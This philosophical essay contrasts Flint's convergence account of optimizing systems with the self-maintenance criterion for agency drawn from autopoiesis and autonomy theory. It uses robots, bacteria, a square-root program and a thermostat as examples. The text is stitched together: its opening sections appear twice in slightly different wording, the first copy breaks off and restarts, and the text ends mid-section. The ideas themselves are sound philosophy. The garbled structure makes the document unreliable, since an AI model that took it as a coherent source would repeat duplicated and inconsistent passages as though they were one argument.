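# Autopoiesis and biological autonomy as a criterion for agency

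## Two tests for whether a system is an agent

Autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "production", is a theory of living things that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed in the early 1970s. They defined a living thing as a system that keeps producing its own parts and processes. Later biologists and philosophers also used the idea to decide what counts as an agent, meaning a system that does things, unlike a stone or a cloud, which only has things happen to it. Some artificial intelligence researchers instead check whether a system reliably reaches the same outcome from many starting points, regardless of how it stays in existence.

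If somebody shifts a vase while a robot is moving it to a certain spot, the robot goes after it and still puts it in the right place. A bacterium swimming towards food also tends to reach it, whichever side it starts from. The two differ in what happens when they fail. If the robot doesn't move the vase, the robot is unchanged and only its owner has lost anything. A bacterium that keeps failing to find food runs out of energy, can no longer repair itself and breaks down.

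Under the *convergence criterion*, a system's goal-directedness is its robust tendency to reach a small set of outcomes. By this test, the robot has as good a claim to agency as the bacterium, perhaps a better one. Under the *self-maintenance criterion*, an agent is a system that helps keep itself in existence through its own regulated activity, so the bacterium qualifies and the robot does not.

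### Convergence on a target

The vocabulary for the convergence criterion comes from Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), an essay on what a computer program that solves an optimization problem has in common with a team of people building a house. Flint's answer is that both are optimizing systems. An *optimizing system* is a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of configurations, the *target set*, from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and still does so when disturbed on the way. The system includes everything involved, which for the house means the builders, the bricks and the building site. If someone pulls down a wall at night, the builders put it up again the next day.

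His smallest example is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with the estimate x = 1 and adjusts x to minimize (x² − 2)², which is zero exactly when x² equals 2. At each step, the program calculates the slope of this function at x, which is 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts 0.001 times the slope from x. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The program stops when the slope is practically zero, by which time x is close to 1.41421356.

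Suppose someone uses a debugger to overwrite the estimate with 5 while the program is running. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. This program starts correcting the estimate at the next step and, given time to converge fully, produces the same output as it would have without the change.

Flint takes the basin of attraction here to be every number that the computer can represent, but the basin of the program he prints is smaller. If the estimate is overwritten with −1, it settles on minus the square root of two. If it is overwritten with 0, where the slope is zero, the program stops at once with the wrong answer. From any value above about 22.4, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the estimate diverges. This slip doesn't harm the definition, and if anything it illustrates Flint's own point that every basin has an outer rim. A system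 that crosses the rim no longer heads for its old target, and Flint then says that the optimizing system "dies". He means that a tendency is lost, which can happen without anything being destroyed.

Many systems do not meet the definition. Nudging one of several moving billiard balls changes where they all come to rest. A satellite pushed into a new orbit stays there. Daniel Filan raised a harder case, the bottle cap, against earlier definitions. The cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, which restricts them to far fewer arrangements than they could otherwise take up. Flint replies that the target set is no smaller than the basin, because a molecule that starts outside the bottle has no tendency to go in.

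One of those earlier definitions was Eliezer Yudkowsky's, which measures optimization by how improbable an outcome is, given that the outcome ranks high in some agent's preferences. That measure helps little in finding out whether something is an agent, because applying it requires knowing the agent's preferences. An observer can apply Flint's definition just by disturbing the system and watching where it goes.

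A critical review beneath the essay fairly points out that mathematicians have long called such target sets "attractors", and that the clause about disturbances is logically redundant. A system that is still inside its basin after a disturbance will, by definition, still head for the target. The clause is still useful in practice, because people find out where a system's basin lies by disturbing the system.

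Flint measures optimizing systems in three ways. *Robustness* is how many dimensions the system can be disturbed along, and how far, without changing where it is heading. The square-root program is robust along one dimension, its stored estimate, and will probably fail if its code is altered. *Duality* is the extent to which the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. The robot and its vase divide cleanly. Such systems are often more robust in one part than the other, and this one can tolerate a lot of interference with the vase but very little with the robot's circuits. *Retargetability* is how easily a tiny physical change gives the system a different target set while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing a few of the robot's memory registers will make it carry the vase somewhere else just as reliably, whereas no microscopic change will make a ball roll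 to a different place in a valley.

Flint does not offer this as a definition of agency. He treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems, and he counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as a weak optimizing system on a continuous scale. Anyone who uses convergence to identify agents must therefore say where on the scale agency begins or add a further requirement. Flint hints at retargetability, remarking that a system may be something like an agent if disturbances can change its target while leaving its robustness intact. The critical review proposes learning instead. The reviewer holds that an agent can steer any world in a class towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in, and that a theory without this requirement must put runaway global warming in the same category as an artificial intelligence.

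Retargetability is an odd thing to value in an agent, though. If someone else can change a robot's goal by altering a few registers, one may wonder in what sense the goal was ever the robot's. This worry motivates the self-maintenance criterion.

### Systems that produce themselves

Moving vases wears out a robot's motors and wiring and does nothing to rebuild them. A living cell's proteins and membrane also break down, but the cell survives because its chemistry keeps replacing them. That chemistry depends in turn on the proteins, many of which speed up its reactions, and on the membrane, which holds the reacting molecules together. This circular arrangement is called *autopoiesis*: a network of processes makes the components that carry out those processes and form the network's boundary.

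Maturana and Varela distinguish a system's organization from its structure. The *organization* is the set of relations that makes the system the kind of thing it is, and the *structure* is the actual parts and relations that realize it at a given time. A bicycle with a new chain has a different structure but is still a bicycle. Melting down the frame destroys its organization. A cell constantly replaces its own molecules, so its structure keeps changing, but it lives for as long as its organization lasts. The cell is unusual because this lasting organization also supplies the changing parts.

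Later theorists put more emphasis on how fragile this arrangement is. In *The Enactive Approach*, Evan Thompson says that he and Ezequiel Di Paolo define an autonomous system as one that is both operationally closed, meaning roughly that its processes result in those same processes, and precarious. A system is *precarious* if its processes would run down without the support of the others. For example, an enzyme taken out of a cell sooner or later degrades, with nothing around it to make another. An arch is not precarious in this sense, because although its stones hold one another up, a stone taken out of it can last for centuries.

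Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic precariousness. The three kinds differ in which aspects of a system are hardwired into its definition and which emerge. The emergent aspects can fall apart without upkeep. The distinction is important for computer models, because a programmer can specify that certain parts never decay.

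In his introduction to the English edition, Maturana and Varela (1980), *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana traces the theory to a question he could not answer. The medical students he taught biology in Santiago in the 1960s always asked what living systems have had in common since life began. Randall Beer's *A Factory that Makes Itself* sorts the usual answers to what life is into lists of material ingredients and lists of characteristics, such as growth, metabolism and self-replication. Maturana had tried a list of characteristics, but to know when it was complete, he would already have to know what a living system was. Meanwhile, his research on colour vision had led him to treat the nervous system as a closed network whose activity the outside world can trigger but does not determine. In 1969 he first described living systems as unities that arise from the circular production of their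 own components. Varela, his former student, returned to Chile in 1970 after a doctorate at Harvard, and *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of Maturana and Varela's joint work on autopoiesis to the end of that year. Their book came out in Chile in 1972, followed by an English paper, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), *Autopoiesis*, with a computer simulation of a minimal case.

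Others had reached similar ideas in different ways. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had published a model in 1958 in which an organism's metabolism and its repair produce each other, and the psychologist Jean Piaget argued in 1967 that an organism, though open to matter and energy, must also form a closed cycle. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, accordingly treat autopoiesis as one of several theories that explain living things primarily by their organization. These theories share the notion of biological autonomy, the subject of a 1979 book by Varela. In 2000 Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno, and separately Wayne Christensen and Cliff Hooker, traced agency back to this kind of autonomy. Di Paolo objected in 2005 that self-production alone lets a system survive only while its surroundings stay steady, and he added *adaptivity*, the capacity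 to detect a drift towards breakdown and correct it in time. By 2015 Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio had restated the idea of circular production in terms of *constraints*, which channel a process while staying unchanged by it over the time considered, as an enzyme does with a reaction. A system has *organizational closure* when its constraints depend on one another for their production or repair. Moreno and Mossio combined closure with adaptivity in a book published the same year, and their work with several colleagues is now often called the theory of autonomy.

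The theory's position on purpose changed as it developed. Maturana was convinced that living systems could not be defined by purpose or function, because such notions always refer to something outside the system, and his essay with Varela has a chapter on why biology can dispense with them. The autonomy theorists hold that a living thing does have a purpose of its own, which is to continue existing. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *Enactive approach*, concede that the newer ideas extend the original theory and perhaps depart from it. The self-maintenance criterion should therefore not be read back into the work of 1972, in which Maturana and Varela were trying to define life. Other people later extended the theory to agency, using the notion of purpose that Maturana had rejected.

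### Three conditions for agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives the fullest statement of the criterion. Barandiaran and colleagues object that most existing definitions rely on words as unclear as "agent" itself. For example, a well-known artificial intelligence textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. This does not help much in deciding whether a particular machine acts at all. Barandiaran and colleagues start by describing an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. They expect few people to dispute this description, and they derive three conditions from it.

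First, the system must define its own individuality. An observer can draw the line between a system and its environment almost anywhere. The desk, pen, lamp and computer in an office make up a "workplace" because it is useful to group them; nothing about the objects themselves sets them apart from the rest of the room. Similarly, the limits of a gas are set by its container. Bolts and brackets hold a robot together, but it still counts as one functioning thing mainly because its designer judges its performance as a whole. A cell sets its own boundary by making and repairing its membrane and everything inside.

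*Defining Agency* uses a regress argument to explain why this matters for agency. If a system is an individual only because an observer treats it as one, the observer must be an individual too, and if that always takes a further observer, the regress never ends. The argument is sound, but it does not rule out robots as agents. A single observer with an identity of its own would stop the regress, and that observer could then give any number of robots an identity by treating them as individuals. Ruling them out requires the further claim that an identity given by an observer is not enough for acting, which the regress does not establish.

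The next condition, *interactional asymmetry*, is that the system must be the active source of its interactions, but "source" is hard to define. A gliding bird gets nearly all its energy from the wind, yet gliding is surely something the bird does, so being the source can't simply mean supplying the energy. Another option is to look for a statistical pattern in which changes inside the agent precede and predict changes outside. This may not distinguish a person who dives off a cliff from one who falls, because except for a split second at the top, gravity and air determine how both bodies move and the physics is almost the same.

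Barandiaran and colleagues settle for something weaker than causation, which they call modulation. Let S be the state of the system and E the state of its environment. Each changes in a way that depends on both:

dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E)

The two equations are symmetrical, and they hold under a set of background conditions, Q, that governs how system and environment affect each other. The asymmetry comes in with a third equation. For some stretch of time, T, the system changes one or more of those conditions, p, in a way that depends on its own state:

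Δp = H(S)

A diver who pushes off a rock changes the forces acting on her by breaking contact with it. The environment can change the terms of an interaction by accident, but it doesn't typically do so. An agent does this systematically and repeatedly, though not necessarily all the time. A gliding bird therefore counts as an agent, because it changes how the wind affects it by moving its wing slightly.

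Two of the paper's examples fail only this condition. The first is a cell undergoing passive osmosis, in which water crosses the membrane because of a difference in concentration. The cell is an individual, and the flow may even benefit it by balancing the sugar inside, but the water would cross anyway, and the cell's organization does nothing to steer it. The second is a kitten being warmed by its mother. The kitten is an individual, and the warmth serves one of the kitten's own norms by keeping its temperature within the range in which it can live, but the mother brings the interaction about. A patient undergoing surgery is in the same position.

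The paper's definition of agency applies to a system with respect to a particular interaction, or "coupling", with its environment, so the same kitten may be an agent when it crawls to its mother but not when she carries it. A kitten that mews until its mother comes is presumably modulating the interaction through her, though the paper does not discuss this case.

The last condition is normativity. A *norm* is a standard by which an activity can succeed or fail, and the system must regulate its interactions by norms of its own. The tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease does not meet this condition. The person is an individual, and the movement comes from their own body and uses its energy. Yet nobody calls the tremor an action, because it is not directed at anything the person is trying to achieve or needs to maintain, so it can neither succeed nor fail. Planets do not meet the condition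 either, since they never fail to follow the law of gravity. An onlooker may judge a movement by some standard, but that does not make the standard the system's own.

A system can get a norm of its own from its precariousness. A cell will cease to exist unless its reactions run in certain ways and its surroundings supply certain things. The states in which it can continue to exist form its *viability set*, and relative to that set some events are good for the cell and some are bad, regardless of who is observing. The paper follows the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that a stone persists by inertia, while an organism must act to persist.

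The whole criterion depends on this step, which is open to challenge. A cell must pump ions to survive, but it is a further claim that it *ought* to pump them, and a sceptic may say that "ought" is only a colourful way of restating the fact. Even so, I think the sceptic must accept that how the cell works determines which states end it, while nothing comparable determines the right place for the vase.

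## Two tests for whether a system is an agent

Autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "production", is a theory of living things that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed in the early 1970s. It defines a living thing as a system that keeps producing the parts and processes it is made of. Later biologists and philosophers used the idea to decide what counts as an agent, meaning a system that does things, unlike a stone or a cloud, which only has things happen to it. Some artificial intelligence researchers instead test whether a system reliably reaches the same outcome from many starting points, regardless of how it stays in existence.

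A robot instructed to move a vase to a certain spot will go after the vase if somebody shifts it, and still put it in the right place. A bacterium swimming towards food also tends to reach it, whichever side it starts from. The two differ in what happens when they fail. If the robot fails, it is unchanged and only its owner loses anything. A bacterium that keeps failing to find food runs out of energy, can no longer repair itself and breaks down.

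According to the *convergence criterion*, goal-directedness is a robust tendency to reach a small set of outcomes, so the robot has as good a claim to being an agent as the bacterium, perhaps a better one. According to the *self-maintenance criterion*, an agent is a system that helps to keep itself in existence through its own regulated activity, which includes the bacterium but not the robot.

### Convergence on a target

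The vocabulary for the convergence criterion comes from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint argues that a computer program solving an optimization problem and a team of people building a house both belong to optimizing systems. An *optimizing system* is a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of configurations, the *target set*, from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps this tendency when something disturbs it on the way. For example, if someone pulls down a wall of the house at night, the builders put it up again the next day. The system in this example includes everything involved in the construction, such as the builders, the bricks and the building site.

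His smallest example is a program that computes the square root of two. The program stores an estimate, x, which starts at 1, and adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² as small as possible, since this quantity is zero exactly when x² equals 2. At each step, the program calculates the slope at x, which is 4x(x² − 2), multiplies it by 0.001 and subtracts the result from x. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The program stops when the slope is practically zero and x is close to 1.41421356.

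Now suppose that someone uses a debugger to overwrite the estimate with 5 while the program is running. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. This program starts correcting the estimate at the next step and, given time to converge, produces the same output as it would have without the change.

Flint's program, as printed, does not reach the square root of two from every number the computer can represent, though he takes all of them to be its basin of attraction. If the estimate is overwritten with −1, it settles on minus the square root of two. If it is overwritten with 0, where the slope is zero, the program stops at once with the wrong answer. Above about 22.4, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the estimate diverges. The error doesn't undermine Flint's definition, and if anything it illustrates his own point that every basin has an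 outer edge. When a system crosses that edge, it no longer heads for its old target, and Flint says that the optimizing system "dies". He means that it loses a tendency, not that anything is necessarily destroyed.

Many systems fall outside the definition. Nudging one of several moving billiard balls changes where they all come to rest. Pushing a satellite moves it to a new orbit, where it stays. A bottle cap is a harder case, which Daniel Filan raised against earlier definitions. It keeps water molecules inside a bottle, which limits them to far fewer arrangements than they could otherwise take up. Flint replies that the target set is no smaller than the basin, because a molecule that starts outside the bottle has no tendency to go in.

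An earlier definition by Eliezer Yudkowsky measures optimization by how improbable an outcome is, given that the outcome ranks high in some agent's preferences. This measure is of little help in finding out whether something is an agent, because applying it requires knowing the agent's preferences. An observer can apply Flint's definition just by disturbing the system and watching where it goes.

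A critical review beneath the essay fairly points out that mathematicians have long called such target sets "attractors", and that the clause about disturbances is logically redundant. By definition, a system that is still inside its basin after a disturbance will still head for the target. In practice, though, the clause is the useful part, because people find out where a system's basin lies by disturbing it.

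Flint measures optimizing systems in three ways. *Robustness* is the number of dimensions along which one can disturb the system without changing where it is heading, and how large a disturbance it can absorb. The square-root program is robust along only one dimension, the stored estimate, and changing its code will probably make it fail. *Duality* is the extent to which the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. The robot and its vase divide cleanly. Such systems often have lopsided robustness, and this one can tolerate a lot of interference with the vase but very little with the robot's circuits. *Retargetability* is how easily a tiny physical change can give the system a different target set while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing a few memory registers in the robot will make it move the vase somewhere else just as reliably. Generally, no microscopic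 change to a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley will make it end up in a different place.

Flint treats goal-directed agents as a smaller class within the optimizing systems and does not offer convergence as a definition of agency. He counts the ball in the valley as a weak optimizing system, at the low end of a continuous scale. Anyone who uses convergence as the mark of an agent therefore has to say where on the scale agency begins or add a further requirement. Flint hints at retargetability, remarking that a system may be something like an agent if disturbances can change its target but leave its robustness intact. The critical review proposes learning instead. In the reviewer's view, an agent can steer any of a class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in, and a theory that leaves this out has to put runaway global warming in the same category as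 an artificial intelligence.

Retargetability is an odd quality to value in an agent, though. Under the self-maintenance criterion, a goal has to belong to the system that pursues it, and one can question whether a robot's goal was ever its own if someone else can change it by altering a few registers.

### Systems that produce themselves

A robot that moves vases wears out its own motors and wiring but does not repair or replace them. A living cell's proteins and membrane also break down, but the cell survives only because its chemistry replaces them. That chemistry depends on the proteins, many of which speed up its reactions, and on the membrane, which holds the reacting molecules together. *Autopoiesis* is the name for this circular organization, in which a network of processes makes the components that sustain the network and form its boundary.

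Maturana and Varela distinguish a system's organization from its structure. The *organization* is the set of relations that makes the system the kind of thing it is, and the *structure* is the actual parts and relations that realize it at a given time. Replacing a bicycle's chain changes its structure, but it is still a bicycle. Melting down the frame destroys its organization. A cell constantly replaces its own molecules, so its structure keeps changing, but it lives as long as its organization lasts. The cell is peculiar because its organization also supplies the new parts.

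Later theorists put more emphasis on how fragile this arrangement is. Evan Thompson writes in *The Enactive Approach* that he and Ezequiel Di Paolo define an autonomous system as one that is both operationally closed and precarious. Operational closure means, roughly, that the system's processes result in those same processes. *Precariousness* means that the processes would run down without support from one another. The stones of an arch hold one another up, but they aren't precarious in this sense, because a stone removed from the arch can last for centuries. An enzyme removed from a cell eventually degrades, and nothing around it can make another.

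*The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) distinguishes systemic, processual and thermodynamic precariousness. The three kinds differ in which aspects of a system are built into its definition and which emerge, and can therefore fall apart without upkeep. The distinction is important for computer models, because a programmer can stipulate that certain parts never decay.

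The theory began with a question that Maturana could not answer. His medical students in Santiago in the 1960s always asked what living systems have had in common since life began, he recalls in the introduction to *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980), the English edition of his work with Varela. Randall Beer's *A Factory that Makes Itself* sorts the usual scientific accounts of life into lists of material ingredients and lists of characteristics, such as growth, metabolism and self-replication. Maturana had tried a list of characteristics, but to know when it was complete, he would already have had to know what a living system was. Meanwhile, his research on colour vision had led him to treat the nervous system as a closed network, whose activity the outside world can trigger but does not determine. In 1969 he first described living systems as unities that arise from the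 circular production of their own components. Varela, his former student, returned to Chile in 1970 after a doctorate at Harvard, and *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of their joint work on autopoiesis to the end of that year. Their book came out in Chile in 1972. *Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) then presented the idea in English, with a computer simulation of a minimal case.

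Others had already reached similar ideas in different ways. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had published a model in 1958 in which an organism's metabolism and its repair produce each other, and the psychologist Jean Piaget argued in 1967 that an organism, though open to matter and energy, must also form a closed cycle. Bich and Arnellos's *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology* therefore treats autopoiesis as one of several theories that explain living things primarily by their organization. These theories share the notion of biological autonomy, the subject of a 1979 book by Varela. In 2000 Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno, and separately Wayne Christensen and Cliff Hooker, traced agency to this kind of autonomy. Di Paolo objected in 2005 that self-production alone lets a system survive only while its surroundings stay steady, and he added *adaptivity*, the capacity to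 detect and correct a drift towards breakdown in time to prevent it. In 2015 Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio restated the idea of circular self-production in terms of *constraints*, which channel a process while staying unchanged by it over the time considered, as an enzyme does with a reaction. When the constraints in a system depend on one another for their production or repair, the system has *organizational closure*. Moreno and Mossio combined closure with adaptivity in a book published the same year, and the approach is now called autonomy theory.

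Maturana was convinced that living systems could not be defined by purpose or function, because such notions always refer to something outside the system. His essay with Varela has a chapter on why biology can dispense with them. The autonomy theorists, however, hold that a living thing has a purpose of its own, its continued existence. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *Enactive approach*, concede that the newer ideas extend the original theory and perhaps depart from it. It would therefore be a mistake to read the self-maintenance criterion back into the 1972 work, in which Maturana and Varela were trying to define life. Others later developed the criterion for agency, using the notion of purpose that Maturana had rejected.

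### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) set out the criterion in detail. They object that most existing definitions rely on words as unclear as "agent" itself. A well-known artificial intelligence textbook, for example, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors. This definition is little help in deciding whether a given machine acts at all. Barandiaran and his colleagues start by describing an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. They expect few people to dispute this description, and they derive three conditions from it.

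First, the system must define its own individuality. An observer can draw the line between a system and its environment almost anywhere. The desk, pen, lamp and computer in an office make up a "workplace" because it is convenient to group them; nothing about the objects themselves sets them apart from the rest of the room. Similarly, a container fixes the limits of the gas inside it. A robot's mechanical structure holds it together, but it still counts as one functioning thing mainly because its designer judges its performance as a whole. A cell, by contrast, sets its own boundary by making and repairing its membrane and everything inside.

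*Defining Agency* uses a regress to argue that this matters for agency. If a system is an individual only because an observer treats it as one, then the observer must be an individual too, and if that takes a further observer, the regress never ends. This argument is sound, but it does not show that robots whose identity depends on an observer cannot be agents. A single observer with an identity of its own is enough to stop the regress, and that observer could then give an identity to any number of robots. Ruling the robots out as agents takes a further premise, that an identity given by an observer is not enough for acting.

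The next condition, *interactional asymmetry*, is that the system must be the active source of its interactions. It is hard to say what "source" means. An agent doesn't seem to need to supply the energy for what it does, since gliding is surely something a bird does, even though the wind supplies nearly all the energy. A statistical test, which looks for changes inside the agent that precede and predict changes outside, has trouble distinguishing a person who dives off a cliff from one who falls. Except for a split second at the top, the physics is almost the same, because gravity and air determine how both bodies move.

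Barandiaran and colleagues settle for something weaker than causation, which they call modulation. Let S be the state of the system and E the state of its environment. Each changes in a way that depends on both:

dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E)

The two equations are symmetrical, and they hold under a set of background conditions, Q, that governs how system and environment affect each other. The asymmetry comes in with a third equation. For some stretch of time the system changes a part of those conditions, p, in a way that depends on its own state:

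Δp = H(S)

When a diver pushes off a rock, contact with the rock ends and a different set of forces governs the diver's motion. The environment can change the conditions of an interaction in this way by accident, but it doesn't typically do so. An agent does it systematically and repeatedly, though it need not do it all the time. A gliding bird therefore counts as an agent, because a slight movement of its wing changes how the wind will affect it.

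Passive osmosis fails only this condition. When water crosses a cell's membrane because of a difference in concentration, the cell is an individual, and the flow may even benefit it by balancing the sugar inside. But the water would cross anyway, and the cell's organization does nothing to steer it. A kitten warmed by its mother fails this condition too. The kitten is an individual, and the warmth serves one of the kitten's own norms by keeping its temperature within the range in which it can live, but the mother brings the interaction about. Similarly, a patient undergoing surgery fails because the surgeon performs the operation.

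The paper's definition applies to a system with respect to a particular interaction, or "coupling", with its environment, so the same kitten may be an agent when it crawls to its mother and not when she carries it. A kitten that mews until its mother comes is presumably modulating the interaction through another animal, and so would also count as an agent.

The last condition is normativity. A *norm* is a standard by which an activity can succeed or fail, and the system must regulate its interactions by norms of its own. The tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease does not meet this condition. The person is an individual, and the movement comes from the person's own body and uses its energy. Yet nobody calls the tremor an action, because it is not regulated by anything the person is trying to achieve or needs to maintain, so it can neither succeed nor fail. Planets do not meet the condition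 either, since they never fail to follow the law of gravity. An observer's standard does not count, because the success or failure would then be the observer's.

A system can get a norm of its own from its precariousness. A cell will cease to exist unless its reactions run in certain ways and its surroundings supply certain things. The states in which it can continue to exist form its *viability set*, and relative to that set some events are good for the cell and others are bad, regardless of who observes them. Barandiaran and colleagues follow the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an organism has to keep doing something to exist, while inert matter simply persists.

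The whole criterion depends on this step, which is open to challenge. It is a fact that a cell must pump ions to survive, but saying that it *ought* to pump them is a further claim, and a sceptic may say that "ought" is only a colourful way of restating the fact. The sceptic must still accept that the cell's own workings determine which states will destroy it, while nothing in the robot's workings makes one spot the right place for the vase until somebody programs it in.

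Barandiaran and colleagues describe a system that would meet all three conditions as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other and would run down in isolation. The system also alters the constraints on its coupling with the environment in a way that helps to maintain some of its own processes. The word "some" makes the definition more permissive than it looks, since an action need not save the agent's life. The processes also don't have to be chemical. Patterns of brain activity or social habits might form such a network, and they regard life as sufficient for agency but not necessary, so an artificial agent is possible in principle. However, a footnote adds a restriction relevant to machines, which is that the regulation has to come from the system as a whole. A controller that follows a fixed rule, whatever state the rest of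 the system is in, amounts to an outside constraint.

The three authors arrived at their conditions by consulting the ordinary use of words like "action", but ordinary use supports conflicting conclusions. They remark at the outset that an insect-like robot already seems to be a minimal case of agency, yet their individuality condition counts against most robots. A reader who is more confident about the robot than about the condition could reasonably drop the condition.

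There are four questions to ask about any candidate agent. Does it converge, reaching a small target set from a wide basin despite disturbance? Does it produce itself, so that its processes make the parts that carry them out? Does it regulate its own survival, changing how it interacts with its surroundings when it drifts towards the edge of its viability set? A system can have self-production or regulation without the other. A cell in a constant bath of nutrients might rebuild itself indefinitely but be unable to respond when the bath turns cold, while a machine built entirely in a factory might find its way to a charger every evening. The fourth question is where the system's norm comes from. The machine may keep itself running only because an engineer specified the battery level at which it should turn back.

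## A thermostat, a robot and a tree: who sets the target

A thermostat is about the simplest machine that people describe as having a goal. Suppose that it is 5 °C outside, and that a room loses heat at 0.1 per hour times the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. Someone has set the thermostat to 20 °C. Whenever the room is colder than this, the thermostat switches on a heater that adds 3 °C per hour. While the heater is on, the room's temperature, T, changes at the rate

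dT/dt = 3 − 0.1(T − 5)

If the room starts at 10 °C, its temperature after t hours is 35 − 25e^(−0.1t). The room would settle at 35 °C if the heater never switched off, because at that temperature it would lose 3 °C per hour, as much as the heater adds. It reaches 20 °C when e^(−0.1t) equals 0.6, which takes about 5.1 hours. From then on, the heater only has to replace the 1.5 °C per hour that the room loses, so it runs about half the time.

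The room also returns to about 20 °C from other starting temperatures. If somebody opens a window and the room drops to 12 °C, it recovers about 4.3 hours after the window is shut. A room that starts at 25 °C cools to 20 °C in about 2.9 hours with the heater off. The heater can still keep the room near 20 °C if the temperature outside falls to about −10 °C, or if the heater loses nearly half its output. The thermostat, heater and room together are therefore an optimizing system, with a narrow band around 20 °C as the target set.

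If the heater wears out until it adds only 1.2 °C per hour, the room levels off at 17 °C, where it loses heat at the same rate. The thermostat leaves the heater on permanently, and nothing in the system repairs it.

The worn-out system still converges, but on 17 °C. The room reaches that temperature from any starting point and returns to it after a disturbance, so a visitor with a thermometer might well conclude that 17 °C was the target. Turning the dial would reveal the problem, since every setting above 17 °C now gives the same result. But if convergence is the only test, the system's target has changed from 20 °C to 17 °C. The system has failed only if 20 °C is still the standard, which raises the question of whose standard it is.

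This question is older than Flint's essay. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that negative feedback, the self-correction a thermostat performs, could explain purposeful behaviour in both animals and machines. Their paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. They compared a feedback device whose overshoots keep growing to a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as he lifts a glass to his mouth. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, recounts the philosopher Hans Jonas's reply that the patient's movement is a failure because he is trying to drink, and that feedback alone does not provide that standard. The French philosopher of medicine Georges Canguilhem similarly held that only living things, not machines, can be ill.

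In the thermostat's equation, the heater's output is a fixed number, 3, so keeping the room warm does nothing to keep the heater working. That would change if the output kept falling by itself and recovered only while the room was warm.

Flint deliberately leaves out wear and tear. He grants that every optimizing system eventually decays, but points out that people describe a thermostat as keeping a house within a certain temperature range without adding that both will one day fall apart. He suggests either assuming an outside power source or judging a system only up to a chosen time. This is a reasonable simplification for studying convergence, but it leaves out how a system keeps itself going, which is what the self-maintenance criterion is about.

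### Targets that nobody chose

Saying that a thermostat's target is externally specified can mean two things. A designer or user may set the target, for example by turning the dial. Or an observer may choose a target when describing the system, like a visitor who assumes that 17 °C was the room's target. The observer's description doesn't change the thermostat's setting, and an observer can name a target even for a landslide, which nobody designed.

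Flint's definition requires neither a designer nor an observer. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom even if nobody chose that destination and nobody is watching. Flint writes in *The ground of optimization* that people discover optimizing systems rather than design them. The world contains countless basins like this valley, and people use one by putting things into it and letting go. On this view, the thermostat's engineer found an arrangement of parts that tends towards 20 °C by the ordinary laws of physics, and the room would still return to 20 °C if everybody forgot what the dial was for.

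An observer has to decide which quantities to follow and for how long. Over a day, the room goes to 20 °C. Over fifty years without maintenance, the heater fails and the room ends up as cold as the air outside, whatever temperature it started from. The choice of time span determines which tendency the observer finds, but both exist regardless of that choice.

*Defining optimization*, a set of notes on what counts as an optimizing system, raises the more radical worry that someone could claim that whatever a system ends up doing was its target, so that every system would succeed perfectly. A parallel argument applies to preferences, since for any series of choices one can construct a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that those choices maximized. *Defining optimization* does not treat the worry as a serious threat, but it says that a good definition should explain what is wrong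 with it.

Flint's requirement of robustness rules out most such claims. The pattern in which some billiard balls come to rest is not their target, because a nudge while they are rolling changes it. The target set also has to be small compared with the basin, so it can't simply be enlarged to cover every possible result. Flint applies this size requirement to the universe as a whole, which tends towards maximum disorder under the second law of thermodynamics. Nearly all the possible arrangements of its matter are close to maximum disorder, so the supposed target takes up almost the entire basin. He concludes that the universe is not an optimizing system, or is at best an extremely weak one.

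More systems meet these requirements than Flint thinks. One is the billiard table, which he gives as a clear example of a system that does not optimize. If we describe the table by the speeds of the balls as well as their positions, the states in which every ball is still are a tiny fraction of all possible states. Friction brings the balls back to one of those states however often somebody nudges them, so the table converges on stillness much as the ball in the valley converges on the bottom.

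Many systems converge on something dull, as the balls do when they stop. *Defining optimization* accepts this, counting systems with attractors as optimizers and treating agents as a more interesting class among them. The objection that anything can be called a target still fails, because the balls do tend to stop and an observer could have predicted it.

### The robot and the tree

Flint counts a robot whose goal is to move a ball to a certain place as a goal-directed agent. The robot with the vase is the same kind of machine. He counts a tree as an optimizing system but not an agent.

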